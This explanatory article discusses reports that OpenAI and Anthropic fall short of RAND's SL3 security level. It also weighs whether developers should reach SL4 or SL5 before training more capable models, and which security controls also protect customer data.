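On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to Chinese and other state hackers. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two unnamed people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters couldn't independently verify the *Financial Times* report. Other accounts, such as EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI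 and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026), repeat the same reporting and add no independent evidence.

Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, went slightly further than the two sources, saying the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the companies' spending on security didn't match their warnings about AI, and that they "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

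Anthropic disputed how the article characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an assessor who can only read documents and talk to people might not know about a good control that the company keeps secret, or might miss a forgotten copy of the weights on a badly protected server. The lack of access makes the rating less certain, but it doesn't mean that the true level is higher.

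The reply also doesn't change the main conclusion. Anthropic had already written in August that it couldn't stop the most capable state attackers, and the insiders it excludes are among those SL3 is supposed to stop. So there is good evidence that Anthropic is below SL4, and some evidence that it falls short of SL3 on insiders. The public evidence on OpenAI is weaker, because it comes mostly from the two unnamed sources and Rosen. These accounts don't mention Google DeepMind, which is no reason to think its security is better.

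RAND does not require Level 3, and the law in the United States and the European Union does not require any particular RAND level. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) nonetheless describes Level 3 as "required".

The article appeared two days after the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A state would presumably want those discoveries as well as the weights. A method for breaking encryption might fit on a few pages, which could be sent under a 1-megabit cap in less than a second.

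### Should developers reach SL4 or SL5 first?

Some critics go further and conclude that developers shouldn't build more capable models until they can protect them from states. They argue that a much stronger model could do grave harm if someone misused it, for instance to find ways into power grids or help design weapons. Whoever steals the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't get the weights back. Capable states have good reason to steal them, and SL3 probably wouldn't stop them. Better security takes years to build, so a developer that doesn't start until it has a dangerous model will have to run that model for years without adequate protection.

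Someone can steal a model's weights as soon as training begins to produce something useful, even if the company keeps the model in-house. This is why the critics want the security in place before training and not just before release.

It is unclear how much harm a theft by a state would do, because a state with strong models of its own might gain little from stealing another. If its best model is six months behind, the theft may put it ahead by only about six months of development. That gain could still matter a great deal if the stolen model can find flaws in other countries' computer systems faster than defenders can fix them. Criminals who could never have broken into the developer might also steal the weights from a less careful government.

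How far SL4 would help is also uncertain, since nobody has published a test of a frontier developer at that level. It could be worthwhile even if it didn't stop every attack. Suppose, as an invented example, that SL4 cut a state's chance of success from 50% to 10% per serious attempt. Over five attempts, the state's chance of succeeding at least once would fall from 97% to about 41%. Even an improvement that large might not be enough against an attacker who keeps trying.

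Money is probably the weakest objection to stronger security. Frontier developers spend billions of dollars on computing, and special hardware, guards and a larger security team would cost much less than losing the model weights, their most valuable asset. Lost research time is a bigger problem. Rosen recommends isolating systems, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting employees' access, which could all slow model development. If 1,000 researchers each lost half an hour a day to approvals and separate networks, the company would lose the work of about 60 full-time people. Good interfaces could reduce the loss, but they would also take time to build.

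Competition increases the downside of the delay. If one careful company stops for two years and three others don't, the less careful companies will have the most advanced models. Anthropic justified its new policy in February 2026 with much the same reasoning. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, but it also supports Neuberger's suggestion of a rule that binds every developer. And a developer that races ahead with weak security may end up helping whoever steals its model, since a two-year lead is worth little if a rival state can copy the model in a week.

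Companies probably can't reach the top of the scale without government help. Rosen wants the US government to share specialist expertise and classified threat assessments. An intelligence agency may know which routers a foreign service can already break into, and a private company has no good way to find out. This help would also create problems. Agencies might want a say in how the models are used, and companies with many foreign employees and customers would find secret work awkward. Governments are vulnerable to theft too, and RAND cites breaches at several American intelligence agencies.

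Requiring SL4 before developers move to more capable models is much more practical than requiring SL5. Nobody appears to know how to run a commercial model at SL5, so requiring it would in effect ban more capable models for an unknown period. People who think the danger is extreme may accept that. For everyone else, a more defensible rule would require every leading developer to reach SL4 by a fixed date and have outside testers confirm it. Until then, each developer could at least hold back the models that would be most dangerous if stolen. Even this approach would depend on other countries, since a rule that bound only American companies wouldn't slow a foreign developer.

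### Which controls also protect customer content

A customer has a direct interest in some of these measures, but not all of them.

| Control | Does it also protect customer content? |
|---|---|
| Fewer copies | Yes, if the provider applies it to stored conversations and backups |
| Two-person approval | Only if it covers the tools and keys that open customer content |
| Hardened interface | Not directly; the equivalent is a review tool that opens one conversation at a time |
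| Limit on outgoing data | Hardly for one conversation, but it slows bulk theft |
| Confidential computing | Yes, while the model is processing a request |
| Hardware keys, approved software, separate networks and monitoring | Yes, wherever the same systems hold both |

The limit on outgoing data would slow the theft of stored requests. At 4 kilobytes each, 30 million requests come to 120 gigabytes, which a thief would need 11 days to copy at 1 megabit a second. The thief could still take the most valuable requests first.

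Protecting the weights can also conflict with customers' privacy. People can attack a model through its API, for example by sending prompts designed to make the server run their code. RAND's SL3 measures therefore include both automated and manual monitoring of suspicious requests, and manual monitoring means that someone reads what customers typed. A provider that lets no employee read prompts would have to omit the manual monitoring or find a way for software to do the same job.
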